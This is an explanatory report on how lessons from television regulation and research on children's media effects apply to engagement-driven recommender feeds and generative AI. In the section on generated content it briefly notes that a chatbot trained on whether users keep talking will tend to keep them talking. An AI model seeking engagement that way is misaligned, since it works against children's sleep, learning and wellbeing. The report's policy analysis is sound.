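# Aligning Recommender and Generative AI Systems with Child Welfare: What Broadcast Regulation Teaches

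## How television and algorithmic feeds reach children

Recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items for each user from a large collection, now choose much of what children watch. Generative systems, AI models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, have begun to make some of it. Companies mostly tune their feeds for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Engagement differs from child welfare, which means a child's health, safety, learning, sleep, relationships and freedom from exploitation. A feed can serve both, as when a child keeps watching a science program because it is good, but its design does not guarantee this.

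Television raised the same problem decades earlier. Commercial stations made money by selling advertisers access to audiences, including children. Governments tried advertising limits, requirements to air educational programs, ratings, and blocking devices. Researchers measured some of the results, and there are records of how broadcasters complied with the rules or evaded them. How much of that experience applies to feeds and generative AI depends on how each medium works.

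### Broadcasting under license

A television station needs radio spectrum, and two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same area without interfering with each other. Governments therefore issue a limited number of licenses and attach conditions to them, through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States and Ofcom in the United Kingdom. Since 1927, American law has tied licenses to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC (2026) restated the reasoning in a public notice to stations: the government picks one speaker for a channel, excludes everyone else, and gives the winner free use of a resource that sells for billions at auction. In exchange, the station acts as a trustee for the community it serves.

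According to a 1995 FCC document, Congress thought market forces had produced "disturbingly little" educational programming for children, and it told the agency to consider a station's service to children when deciding whether to renew its license. The underlying "public interest" standard was weak because it was vague. Brookings' *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* explains that the Communications Act of 1934 left the term undefined, and that the federal judge Henry Friendly complained that the criteria changed to suit each case.

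A commercial television station broadcasts its programs for free and sells advertising time. Public broadcasters such as the BBC, which is funded mainly by a household fee, are the exception. Everyone within range of the signal receives the same program at the same time, on a schedule the station publishes in advance. A parent or regulator can find out what children saw by watching the same channel. The station learns about its audience slowly, from surveys of sample households, and cannot tailor the program to an individual child.

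In the United States, the FCC issued a policy statement on children's television in 1974 and withdrew its advertising guidelines in 1984. Congress passed the Children's Television Act in 1990, and the first rules under it took effect in 1991. In 1996 Congress required program ratings and a blocking chip in television sets, and the FCC adopted a weekly minimum of three hours of educational programming, which took effect in 1997. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998. The FCC extended its children's television rules to digital channels in 2004 and loosened them in 2019.

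American lawmakers usually prefer self-regulation, so each of these laws needs explaining. In *From TV to social media to "ambient" AI*, Jordan and Natarajan (2024) reviewed thirty years of children's media policy and concluded that Congress acts when several conditions coincide. In the 1990s there were hundreds of studies linking television violence to aggression, polls in which more than 80 percent of Americans thought television programming especially harmful to children, a sympathetic administration, and support in both parties. They saw the same conditions forming around social media.

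Jordan and Natarajan are less hopeful about what such laws achieve. The V-chip, a blocking device, did little to reduce what children saw of problematic content, and nobody had seriously tested beforehand whether families could or would use it. The educational minimum did better. The proportion of "highly educational" programs rose from 29 percent in 1998 to 49 percent in 1999, although one in five of the programs that stations labeled educational had no discernible educational value. Jordan and Natarajan conclude that companies comply in visible ways without changing their business model. Their recent example is the "take a break" reminder, which Instagram and other apps introduced soon after the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to Congress in 2021. Their short essay covers too few cases to establish this as a rule, but the claim is specific enough to check against the rest of the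 record.

### How a feed chooses

A feed has no schedule, so software assembles a new sequence for an account each time someone opens it. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and her co-authors compared several large platforms and found that they all used much the same pipeline.

The recommender system first gathers candidates with a fast, rough filter, because the whole collection is too large to examine closely. In industrial systems, this filter cuts billions of items to tens of thousands, according to *FORGE* (2025). Some candidates come from accounts the user follows, some from things friends have liked, and some only resemble what the user has watched before. Many of the safety worries concern material the user never asked for.

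A slower model then predicts whether this user would click on each candidate, whether she would like or share it, and how long she would watch. The model has learned from logs of what the service showed people and how they reacted. The system turns each video into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar videos, so that it can compare the candidate with the user's history. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from YouTube and Google DeepMind about compressing these numbers, gives the example of a history of 200 videos at 256 numbers each, which makes 51,200 numbers for a single training example.

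The platform next combines the predictions into one score per video. The quantity this score estimates is the ranking objective, and choosing it is a business decision. YouTube uses what it calls "valued watchtime", which combines a prediction of how long the user will watch a video with an estimate of how much she will value it. The platform orders the feed by score, with some adjustments. It spaces out videos from the same creator, inserts advertisements, and sometimes moves up items that the company wants to promote, a practice called "heating" in leaked TikTok documents.

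The child's response then becomes data for the next round of recommendations. TikTok shows one video at a time until she swipes, so it can measure how long she was willing to watch each one, even if she presses nothing else.

Engineers also learn from users' responses. They try a change on some users, compare them with the rest, and keep the change if a chosen metric rises. Li and colleagues judged their compression method by "Online Satisfied Engagement", which combines prolonged watch time with positive interactions such as likes and saves. In one test it rose by 0.09 percent across the site and by 0.80 percent on the page where people watch videos. The team describes gains of this size, at YouTube's scale, as substantial shifts in daily behavior. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes how Baidu merged candidate-gathering and ranking into one system, and the reported gains again include total watch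 duration. The measure of success has therefore stayed much the same even as the pipeline changes. If an update lengthens viewing by keeping nine-year-olds up past their bedtime, the extra minutes count as an improvement under this kind of metric.

Many of these general-audience services bar children under 13 in their terms, but Jordan and Natarajan cite an estimate that nearly four in ten children under that age are active on social media.

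### When the system makes the item

A recommender system chooses among existing items, while a generative system creates new ones. A child who asks for a story about a dragon at her school gets one that perhaps no other child will ever read. No editor commissioned it, and nobody checks it before she reads it, whereas a producer watches a television episode before it airs. Companies train their models to refuse some requests and automatically filter inputs and outputs, but the filters make mistakes.

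Generated material also reaches children through recommender systems when someone produces videos in bulk and uploads them. A moderator or researcher can find those videos afterwards, but the company's own log may be the only lasting copy of a private exchange with a chatbot. Chatbots, like feeds, can be optimized for engagement. A company that trains its model on whether users keep talking will tend to get a model that keeps them talking. For Jordan and Natarajan, this similarity between feeds and chatbots is a reason to regulate their common design features together. They argue that lawmakers who treat social media and AI separately leave a gap that the industry can exploit.

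### Why engagement is a weaker guide for children

Platforms can seldom measure whether a person found something worthwhile, so they measure what the person did. This substitute is reasonable to defend for adults, because an adult who keeps watching could have stopped, usually knows when someone is selling something, and is often the customer. The defense has well-known flaws even for adults, and each part of it is weaker for children.

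To stop watching or scrolling, a child needs executive function, the mental abilities used to keep a plan in mind and override an impulse. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) pooled four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 tasks. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15, more slowly until 18, and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. Jordan and Natarajan, citing other research, put the plateau of self-regulation in the mid-20s. This disagreement matters for laws about older teenagers but hardly at all for a nine-year-old, whose fastest improvement is still to come.

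In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation* (2018), Alexis Hiniker, a researcher at the University of Washington, described a test closer to everyday tablet use than laboratory tasks are. Her team built an app in which young children made their own playlist of YouTube videos. In some sessions the app stopped when the playlist ended, and in others it automatically played more videos. When it stopped, children regularly put the tablet away themselves, often announcing what they would do next, although they knew they could watch more. With autoplay they watched more, were less likely to switch off on their own, and more often needed a parent to step in. The videos and the choices available were the same in both cases. Hiniker reports no comparison with adults, who are also susceptible to autoplay, so only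 the age studies suggest that children are worse at resisting it. But her result casts doubt on watch time as a measure of what a child wants, because autoplay caused the extra viewing.

Children also recognize persuasion late. Researchers distinguish an advertisement's selling intent (to get you to buy) from its persuasive intent (to change what you think of the product). *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising* (Carter, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that most children under 8 cannot appreciate the commercial purpose of television advertising. The researchers showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12. Understanding rose with age, but only 40 percent of those aged 11 and 12 grasped the persuasive intent. *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011) found that understanding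 of particular tactics grew between ages 8 and 12, with a marked rise around 10, and that celebrity endorsement was among the easier tactics to understand. Recognizing persuasion is probably harder online, as *Children's Recognition of Advertisements* suggests that young children spot advertisements far less well on web pages than on television.

*Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17 and found that greater understanding of advertising did not protect them from its influence. Advertising for unhealthy products still improved their attitudes to the brand or product. The pooled estimate rests on nine studies, and the researchers could not properly test how the effect varies with age. Still, the finding counts against ending protection at any particular age. A ranking system logs a success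 when a child watches a sponsored toy video to the end, whether or not she knew it was advertising.

Advertisers pay for children's attention and parents pay for devices and subscriptions, while the children themselves pay nothing. Edelson's Knight First Amendment Institute paper describes feeds as "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second", since session length and return visits are proxies for the attention that platforms sell. Parents might correct for this if they could see what they were paying for, but many do not see it. In another study that Hiniker describes for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, children aged 4 to 6 played beside a parent, first with ordinary toys and then with their favorite tablet games. With the tablet, children talked to the parent less and often hunched over the screen so that the parent could not see it, and parents were more likely to look bored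 or wander off. Drawing apps and open-ended games that followed the child's pace did much better, so the problem is particular designs more than screens themselves.

### Where the comparison with television weakens

The most obvious difference between television and algorithmic feeds is volume. A station has 168 hours a week to fill, and a regulator or a university team can sample a season of it. A large platform draws on billions of items, too many for anyone to watch. On a platform, a rule that depends on someone judging each program has to rely instead on automatic classification, uploaders' declarations, or samples.

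A station's program log shows what every child who tuned in could see. Because feeds are personalized, a platform's catalog of available content reveals very little about what a given child actually saw. Published code, such as the feed code X released on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), helps only partly, because nobody can work out what an account's owner was shown without the account's history. Personalization also has an advantage that broadcasting never had. A feed could in principle slow down at bedtime for a seven-year-old without changing her older brother's.

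Regulators also do not license feeds. If a station fails the public, the FCC can fine it, attach conditions to its renewal, shorten its term, demand an early renewal application or send the case to a hearing. In April 2026 it demanded early renewal applications for all of Disney's ABC stations. Yet the FCC has used its licensing power less often than the statute would suggest. Congress lengthened television licenses from five years to eight, according to the statutory notes on GovInfo, and a critical opinion piece in Common Dreams (2007) called renewal a rubber stamp and denials on public interest grounds "extraordinarily rare". The sanction it reported over children's programming was a fine, a record $24 million against Univision. Fines and reporting duties do not require a license, so the difference between platforms and broadcasters may be smaller in practice than in law. A license tied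 to an undefined standard also gives officials room to punish programming they merely dislike, which is a reason for caution about licensing feeds.

Speech law is the harder obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted in *Red Lion* (1969) that scarce frequencies justify duties on broadcasters, and in *Pacifica* (1978) that broadcasting has the most limited First Amendment protection of any medium. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it declined to extend that treatment to the internet, where there is no comparable scarcity. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* argues that many attempts to regulate ranking invite government control over the flow of information. Jordan and Natarajan report that lawmakers increasingly respond that algorithms have no First Amendment right to enter children's worlds. The outcome depends largely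 on whether a court sees a recommendation as a publisher's judgment or as a product feature. Britain has no First Amendment, and Parliament did not have to rely on scarcity when it gave Ofcom duties over online services in the Online Safety Act 2023. A duty to show children educational videos, the closest equivalent to the television rule, would probably be among the hardest to defend in an American court. Limits on autoplay or late-night notifications have a better chance because they apply regardless of what a video contains.

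## Defining child welfare and measuring what screens do to it

A rule that a feed must be "good for children" would be as vague as the American "public interest" standard. An enforceable rule needs measurable outcomes. Six outcomes cover most of what parents, regulators and researchers argue about.

| Outcome | A usable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Standardized test scores, or whether a child is in the right grade for her age | Changes slowly, and schools and families affect it too |
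| Sleep | Bedtime and hours slept, from a diary or a wrist sensor | Diaries are inaccurate, and sensors are costly in large studies |
| Mental health | A questionnaire score, such as "total difficulties", where higher is worse | Depends on who answers, the parent or the child |
| Safety | How often children meet violent or sexual material or unwanted contact, and how they behave afterwards | Children may not report it, and the gravest harms are too rare for small studies |
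| Freedom from commercial pressure | Minutes of advertising seen, and the share a child recognizes as advertising | Children who recognize an advertisement still respond to it |
| The child's own wishes and rights | The gap between what she planned to watch and what she watched, and whether she was glad afterwards | Young children plan poorly and want what is in front of them |

These outcomes conflict, and the conflicts change as children grow. A four-year-old cannot weigh another cartoon against an hour of sleep, so her parents decide for her. By fifteen, protection can intrude on her privacy, because a service that scans private messages for predators also scans her questions about sexuality or a violent parent. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers people under 18, gives a child's views more weight as she matures and also protects her privacy, her play and her access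 to information. It does not set the ages at which one consideration should outweigh another.

Some conflicts between welfare outcomes arise at any age. A good science documentary at eleven at night helps a child learn but cuts into sleep. Advertising puts commercial pressure on children, but it also pays for services that poorer families could not otherwise afford. A single welfare score would hide the choices between these outcomes in its weights, so reporting the outcomes separately is safer.

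### Television and later test scores

Children who watch a lot of television differ from those who watch little in family income, parents' education and much else, so comparing the two groups can mislead. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used data on American pupils from 1965 and found that they could produce either a strong negative or a strong positive link between viewing and test scores, depending on which family characteristics they held constant. Economists therefore look for cases where some children got more television for reasons unrelated to their families.

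Gentzkow and Shapiro studied television's effect on children by using an accident of timing: it reached some cities years before others. Most American cities got their first station between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. The FCC stopped issuing licenses from September 1948 to April 1952 because it had placed stations too close together and their signals interfered. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 who were tested in a 1965 national survey. In cities that got television in 1948, all three grades had grown up with it. In cities that got it in 1954, the sixth graders had grown up with it, but the twelfth graders had gone without it until they were six. If early television did lasting harm, the twelfth graders in the later cities should have done unusually well compared with the younger pupils there.

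Each extra year of preschool television raised average scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.1 moves a child in the middle of a ranking of 100 up by about four places.) The data ruled out losses larger than about 0.03 per year, but modest harm is still possible, since a loss of 0.03 in each of five preschool years would add up to 0.15. The result also applies only to 1950s programs and doesn't cover viewing at school age.

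Reading scores showed a marginally significant gain of 0.06 per year. The benefits in verbal skills, reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that television's effect depends on what it replaces. A child whose parents seldom read to her hears new words on television, while a child in a more stimulating home may give up a better activity to watch it.

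Test scores alone don't measure the play and sleep that children gave up for television, but surveys from the period give some idea of it. A 1959 study compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day, played for 33 minutes less than children in the other town, and slept for 13 minutes less. In Boston, children with television went to bed almost half an hour later than matched children without it.

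### What *Sesame Street* did

*Sesame Street* first aired in November 1969 with the explicit aim of preparing preschoolers for school. In the first year, the Educational Testing Service evaluated it by encouraging a random group of disadvantaged families to watch, but so many families in the comparison group watched anyway that the experiment failed. For the second year, it chose places where poor families could not receive the program. It gave a random group of families cable television in Winston-Salem and converters for their sets in Los Angeles, and encouraged their children to watch. These children's vocabulary scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the other children's. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, equate this with about an extra year of learning. Critics pointed out that the encouragement itself may have raised scores by signaling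 to families that academic skills mattered.

That trial covered a few hundred children and followed them only early in their lives. Kearney and Levine studied a whole generation, using accidental differences in who could receive *Sesame Street*. Stations on channels 2 to 13 used VHF frequencies, which travel well. Higher channels used UHF, which hills and buildings block more easily, and in 1969 only 54 percent of households with a television had a set that could receive it. Of the 176 public stations that carried *Sesame Street*, 101 were on UHF, and about a third of the population could not get the program.

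The two economists first estimated the share of households in each county that could receive the program. Then they compared children who were preschool age in 1969 with slightly older children from the same county who had already started school. If the program worked, the younger children should have gained most where reception was good.

Richer families were more likely to own newer sets, so a county's coverage partly reflected its wealth. Kearney and Levine therefore used only the variation in coverage that they could predict from the distance to the nearest tower showing the program and whether that tower used UHF, both of which the FCC had settled years earlier. Economists call this an instrumental variables method.

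The main outcome, taken from the 1980 census, was whether a pupil was in the right grade for her age. Coverage was 30 percentage points higher in a typical county with strong reception than in one with weak reception, and this difference raised the share of children in the right grade by 2.9 points. About 20 percent of the sample had fallen behind, so the improvement amounts to roughly one in seven of them. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney put the reduction at 16 percent. Boys gained 3.8 points, partly because more of them were behind to begin with. Black children gained 4.1 points and white children 1.4. The timing also fits, since children who started school before 1969 showed no significant benefit from good reception and those who started that year showed an intermediate one.

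The long-term results are much weaker. By 1990 the exposed children were no more likely to have finished high school or attended college. In 2000 they were about one percentage point more likely to be employed, and their wages were about 0.9 percent higher. Kearney and Levine (2019) call the long-term estimates "generally imprecise" in the published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*. The early gains would predict a wage increase of under 1 percent, close to the estimate, so the data are barely precise enough to distinguish a small lasting benefit from none.

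The method measures access to the program, because nobody knows which of these children watched it. The setting was also unusually favorable. In 1970 only 19 percent of four-year-olds attended preschool, so for many children the alternative to *Sesame Street* was a cartoon or no instruction. Kearney doubts that any single program could have such a large effect now, because none has as large an audience.

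### More channels in Italy and Britain

Both countries switched off analog television region by region between 2008 and 2012, which gave researchers two more natural experiments, this time involving multichannel entertainment. Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026), in *More Channels, Lower Scores*, studied the Italian switch. Households that had no digital decoder before the switch went from seven national channels to more than a hundred, about a dozen of which showed only cartoons and other children's entertainment. Total airtime for such programs rose from 12 hours a day in 2007 to 179 in 2013. Children's viewing of two of the new entertainment channels rose from about 5 minutes a day to nearly 30. Children almost entirely ignored the new educational channel, Rai Scuola.

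Two years after the switch, pupils scored 0.08 standard deviations lower in literacy and 0.12 lower in math than pupils in areas that had not yet switched. About 40 percent of households gained access through the switch, so Caria and colleagues estimate losses of 0.20 and 0.30 for the children in those homes, assuming the switch did not affect anyone else. As a check, the economists randomly reassigned the switchover dates among the areas and found effects as large as the real ones only about 1 percent of the time.

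Primary school pupils lost more than middle school pupils (0.13 against 0.04 in literacy), but with only 16 areas to compare, the difference could be chance. Lost study time is at best part of the explanation for the losses. If television crowded out study, pupils with free afternoons should have lost more than those who stayed at school all day. They did in literacy (0.15 against 0.03), but in math both groups lost about the same.

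Studies of two older expansions of commercial television reached similar conclusions. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) found that the spread of cable in Norway lowered boys' cognitive ability and graduation rates, apparently because light entertainment displaced more stimulating activities. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that Italians who had early access to Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels as children were less cognitively sophisticated as adults, and used this to explain why early access also made people more likely to vote for Berlusconi. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) proposes a different explanation for the voting effect, that the programs taught particular values.

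The British switch, which raised the number of free channels from 5 to 40, had the opposite effect on test scores. Children watched more television, and *Television and Academic Achievement* (Nieto Castro, 2025) found that scores improved, mainly among disadvantaged pupils. The likely reason, according to Lund University's *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?*, is that children from poorer families spent less time in settings where things like drinking happen. Nearly one in five British children aged 10 to 15 had drunk alcohol in the past month. An earlier version of Nieto Castro's paper found no change in time spent on homework.

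The same switch made children's mental health worse. Nieto and Suhrcke (2021), in *The effect of TV viewing on children's obesity risk and mental well-being*, followed children in a national survey and found that their total difficulties scores rose soon after their area switched and kept rising. They estimate that watching one more hour of television a week for a year raises the score by 3.5 percent. This estimate is rougher than the finding that scores rose, because the viewing data are regional rather than individual. Children also spent less time on social and physical activities, and there was suggestive evidence that they gained weight.

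These results are compatible because the effect of an evening of television depends on what it replaces. Watching television instead of drinking in a park may help test scores, while watching it instead of playing football with friends may harm mood. A regulator who looked only at exam results would have called the British switch a success.

The contrast with Italy is harder to explain. The British pupils were about 11, and Italian children of that age also lost little. The Italian switch brought many more cartoons, and most Italian primary schools end at midday. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no study has varied them one at a time.

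### The dispute over violent programs

The American government has been investigating television violence since Senate hearings in 1954. Some psychologists regard the danger as established. Anderson, in *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, wants the public to know about the risks to children. Other psychologists think the effect is close to zero.

Part of the dispute is about how to combine the studies. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), found modest effects on aggressive behavior, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings. Short-term effects were larger in adults and long-term effects larger in children, as one would expect if children learn patterns of behavior from the screen. Attachment Parenting International's *Exposure to media violence* quotes a summary of more than 400 studies that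 gives a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to media violence and aggressive behavior.

Ferguson and Kilburn (2009), in *The Public Health Risks of Media Violence*, corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and estimated an effect of 0.08. They concluded that the evidence did not show media violence to be a significant public health risk. In a related argument about video games, other psychologists objected to Ferguson's statistical adjustments and to the use of a single coder to judge which studies qualified, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Delve Into Data on Video Games and Aggression in Kids*.

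The two figures differ less than the rhetoric about them does. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is small in both cases: 3.6 percent for 0.19 and 0.6 percent for 0.08. A small effect can still matter if millions of children experience it and the outcome is serious, but much of this research measures thoughts, feelings and arousal, which are very different from assault.

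Evidence on actual crime shows the opposite effect, at least in the short run. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* compared assaults on days when violent blockbusters drew large or small audiences. For every extra million people at violent films, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percent that evening, and further after midnight. People inclined to violence were in a cinema when they might have been out drinking. These are effects on cinemagoers over one night, so they tell us very little about a five-year-old's development.

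Evidence of long-term effects on children usually comes from cohort studies, which follow the same people for years. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*, published in 2025, linked watching violent television at preschool age to antisocial behavior in middle adolescence, but only in boys. It controlled for many family characteristics but could not establish that the viewing caused the behavior. Given this evidence, a small long-term effect on children's aggression seems plausible, but there is much less evidence that violent programs produce violent criminals.

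### Feeds and short video

Research on television still applies to much of young children's screen time. In surveys cited by Caria and colleagues, television made up 60 percent of screen time for American children up to age 8 and 53 percent for those aged 8 to 12. Feeds matter more in the teenage years, where the research is newer and weaker.

The largest recent review is *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis of short-form video in *Psychological Bulletin*. According to Gript, it covers 71 studies and 98,299 participants. People who used these services more did worse on tests of attention and self-control and reported more stress, anxiety, depression and loneliness. The associations were about as strong in adults as in adolescents, according to esanum's *TikTok and Co*. This is some evidence against the view that adolescents are especially vulnerable, but it doesn't show how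 these services affect younger children, such as nine-year-olds.

The review's subtitle is right to say "correlates", because the influence could run the other way. An unhappy teenager may scroll because she is unhappy, and a child who already struggles to concentrate may prefer shorter videos. Gentzkow and Shapiro's exercise shows that adding or removing a few control variables can change the sign of such a correlation. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second meta-analysis, also reports associations, so it does not settle which way the influence runs.

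How researchers measure use is also a problem. esanum reports that the associations were strongest in studies that used addiction scales. These scales typically include questions about losing control of use or feeling bad without it, so they partly measure distress. A study that correlates them with anxiety will find a link even if the hours spent watching are harmless. Self-reported viewing time can also be inaccurate. Italian pupils reported watching about an hour of television a day, while meters recorded about three hours for children of similar ages.

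Compulsive use of short video is therefore a reasonable warning sign in an individual child, and an adult should ask the child about it. The reviews are weak evidence that feeds cause poor mental health or poor attention, and equally weak evidence that feeds are safe, since errors in self-reported time tend to hide real effects. Better evidence would come from experiments that change the feed itself for a randomly chosen group and track sleep, mood and attention for months.

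### Does content matter more than hours?

*Sesame Street* suggests that what children watch may matter more than how long they watch. The most direct test of this idea is a trial by Christakis, Garrison and colleagues (2013), *Modifying media content for preschool children*. They recruited 565 parents of children aged 3 to 5 and helped a random group of them replace aggressive programs with educational and prosocial ones, without trying to reduce total screen time.

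After six months, the children in that group scored 2.11 points better on a standard scale of social behavior, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.78 to 3.44. Low-income boys appeared to gain the most, at 6.48 points. The effects had not noticeably faded after a year, although the effect on aggressive and disruptive behavior was no longer statistically significant. The trial found no significant effect on anxiety and withdrawal. Parents knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they saw their children's behavior.

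Content matters when hours stay roughly the same. The trial cannshow that it matters more than hours, because no group of parents cut the hours and kept the programs. The British switchover comes closest to that comparison. Nieto and Suhrcke sorted programs into eight categories and found that the mix changed little while viewing time rose, and children's mental health still got worse. However, categories as broad as "entertainment" can hide a good deal of change. The claim that content matters more than hours holds up best for preschoolers' learning and behavior. For older children's mood and physical activity, hours clearly matter too.

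The effect of an hour of screen time depends on what the child would otherwise have done. At four in the afternoon that might be homework, football or drinking, which is why the same extra hour helped some British pupils and probably hurt many Italian ones. Late on a school night it is almost always sleep, so a limit on late-night use is easier to justify than a limit on daily hours, even without a good experiment on how feeds affect sleep.

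Design features such as autoplay act one step earlier, by lengthening viewing, as they did in Hiniker's playlist study. That study did not measure sleep or learning, so the case against autoplay depends on the extra viewing displacing something better. The three influences are harder to separate in a personalized feed, because a change to the ranking alters what a child sees, how long she stays and how one item follows another. Researchers who only observe users will struggle to separate these effects, but a company could isolate the effect of autoplay by switching it off for a random set of accounts and leaving the ranking unchanged.

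### What a platform can measure and what it cannot

Platforms already hold the data for several useful measures. A company can compute, for accounts it believes belong to children:

- minutes of use after a given hour on school nights, and notifications sent during those hours
- the share of viewing that began with autoplay and not with a choice
- minutes of advertising and sponsored video shown
- how often the feed showed violent or sexual material, as far as its classifiers can recognize it
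- the gap between a limit or playlist that the child set and what she then watched
- answers to a short question, some time later, about whether she was glad she watched

Most of these measures describe exposure or behavior, from which welfare must still be inferred. If a phone is unused after ten at night, its owner may be asleep or may have switched to a tablet. No company has data on a child's use of its competitors' products, and usage logs don't show whether the last hour replaced homework or boredom. Wrong ages and shared devices add more error.

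Measuring learning, actual sleep, mental health and offline behavior requires outside studies that use school records, health surveys or sensors. These studies would be far better if they measured screen time with platform logs rather than children's own guesses. They also need a comparison group. The digital switchover is a useful model because regions switched on different, known dates and schools and surveys were already collecting results. Companies could likewise introduce changes to children's feeds region by region, on dates published in advance. Economists could then compare test scores and mental health between areas that got a new feature early and areas that got it late, without seeing any individual child's viewing history.

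## Deciding which services, content and viewers the rules cover

Before a government can limit advertising or autoplay for children, it has to decide where the limit applies. Lawmakers have applied such limits to content made for children, content that many children watch, and users who are children.

Content made for children is the easiest to identify in advance. The producer of a cartoon about a talking train knows it is for preschoolers, so nobody has to collect data about the viewers. But children also watch a lot that wasn't made for them. A rule that covers only content made for children does almost nothing for a nine-year-old who likes football, talent shows and video game streamers.

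An audience test can cover those programs. British rules on food advertising use one that applies to programs with an unusually high share of child viewers. But a test based on share can miss programs that many children watch. Suppose a talent show has 8 million viewers, 10 percent of them children, and a cartoon has 300,000 viewers, 80 percent of them children. The talent show reaches 800,000 children and the cartoon 240,000, yet a threshold of 25 or 50 percent covers only the cartoon. A test based on the number of children would cover the talent show, but it would restrict what 7.2 million adults see. Audience figures also arrive after the broadcast, and an online service can produce them only if it already knows how old its viewers are.

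Rules that apply based on the user's age suit a personalized feed best, but the company then has to find out the age of every user, including adults, and it will get some ages wrong.

### How television's boundary lost its viewers

American television law defines coverage by content, but uses different ages for different duties. According to the FCC's *Children's Educational Television*, the advertising limits bind broadcast stations, cable operators and satellite providers during programs made and aired primarily for children aged 12 and younger. The Government Accountability Office's *Children's Television Act* (2011) gives game shows as an example of programs outside the limits, even if many children watch them.

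The educational duty covers older children than the advertising limits do, but it applies to fewer companies. Programs for children up to 16 count toward it, so a station can meet part of its duty with a show for 14-year-olds, to which the advertising limits do not apply. Cable and satellite are exempt because Congress tied the duty to the renewal of a station's broadcast license, which a cable channel such as Nickelodeon does not have.

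Children were already leaving the stations the duty applied to. In the 1991–92 season, ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox had 70 percent of children's Saturday-morning viewing. About a decade later they had 30 percent, while Nickelodeon had risen from zero to 21 percent, according to The Seattle Times' *Saturday-morning tradition fades as networks bow out on kids' shows* (2002). Next TV's *Nick Beats All in Sat. Morning* reported that in 1997–98 Nickelodeon became the first cable network to win the Saturday-morning ratings for a whole season, although it reached about 25 million fewer homes than its broadcast rivals. The share of households paying for cable or satellite rose from 56 percent in 1990 to 87 percent in 2007.

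Then viewing moved again, to the internet. The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019) gives Nielsen's estimates for American children aged 2 to 16:

| Minutes of video a day | 2000 | 2013 | 2017 | Children's television rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 115 | 53 | 37 | Educational duty and advertising limits |
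| Cable and other pay television | 134 | 170 | 109 | Advertising limits only |
| Discs | 8 | 4 | 1 | None |
| Internet video | 2 | 48 | 123 | None |

Total viewing hardly changed, but the share on stations with an educational duty fell from 44 percent to 14 percent. Even 14 percent overstates the viewing of educational children's programs, since most of what a broadcast station shows is neither educational nor for children. These figures come from the National Association of Broadcasters, which was asking for looser rules at the time. The rules covered programs made for children, but the association's data from NBC and CBS stations showed that 95 percent of the audience for their educational children's programs was over 18, and around two-thirds was over 55.

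The networks had been losing children for years before the three-hour educational minimum took effect in 1997, so it would be wrong to conclude that regulation drove them away. Cable channels had the advantage of showing children's programs all day. Their programs were not necessarily worse, and parents in GAO's focus groups generally trusted the children's cable channels more than broadcast stations. The assumption that children would keep watching the stations bound by the educational minimum proved wrong. The advertising limits held up better because Congress had included cable from the start, but they applied only to television, so a child who watched the same episode on a computer could see any amount of advertising.

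The children whom the rules still covered were disproportionately poor. The FCC kept most of the educational duty in 2019 partly because low-income and minority families were more likely to depend on a television antenna. That is a decent reason to keep the rule, although it doesn't help the majority of children, who have moved to services the rule doesn't cover.

### "Directed to children" on the internet

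The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to commercial services "directed to children" and to others that have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the law. It decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing several factors, none decisive on its own, including the service's subject matter, visual content, music, language and use of animated characters, as well as evidence about who the audience is.

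The actual-knowledge test gives a general-audience company a reason not to learn its users' ages. For example, YouTube, which officially required account holders to be at least 13, told toy brands that it was "the new 'Saturday Morning Cartoons'" while telling content providers that it had no users under 13, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement*.

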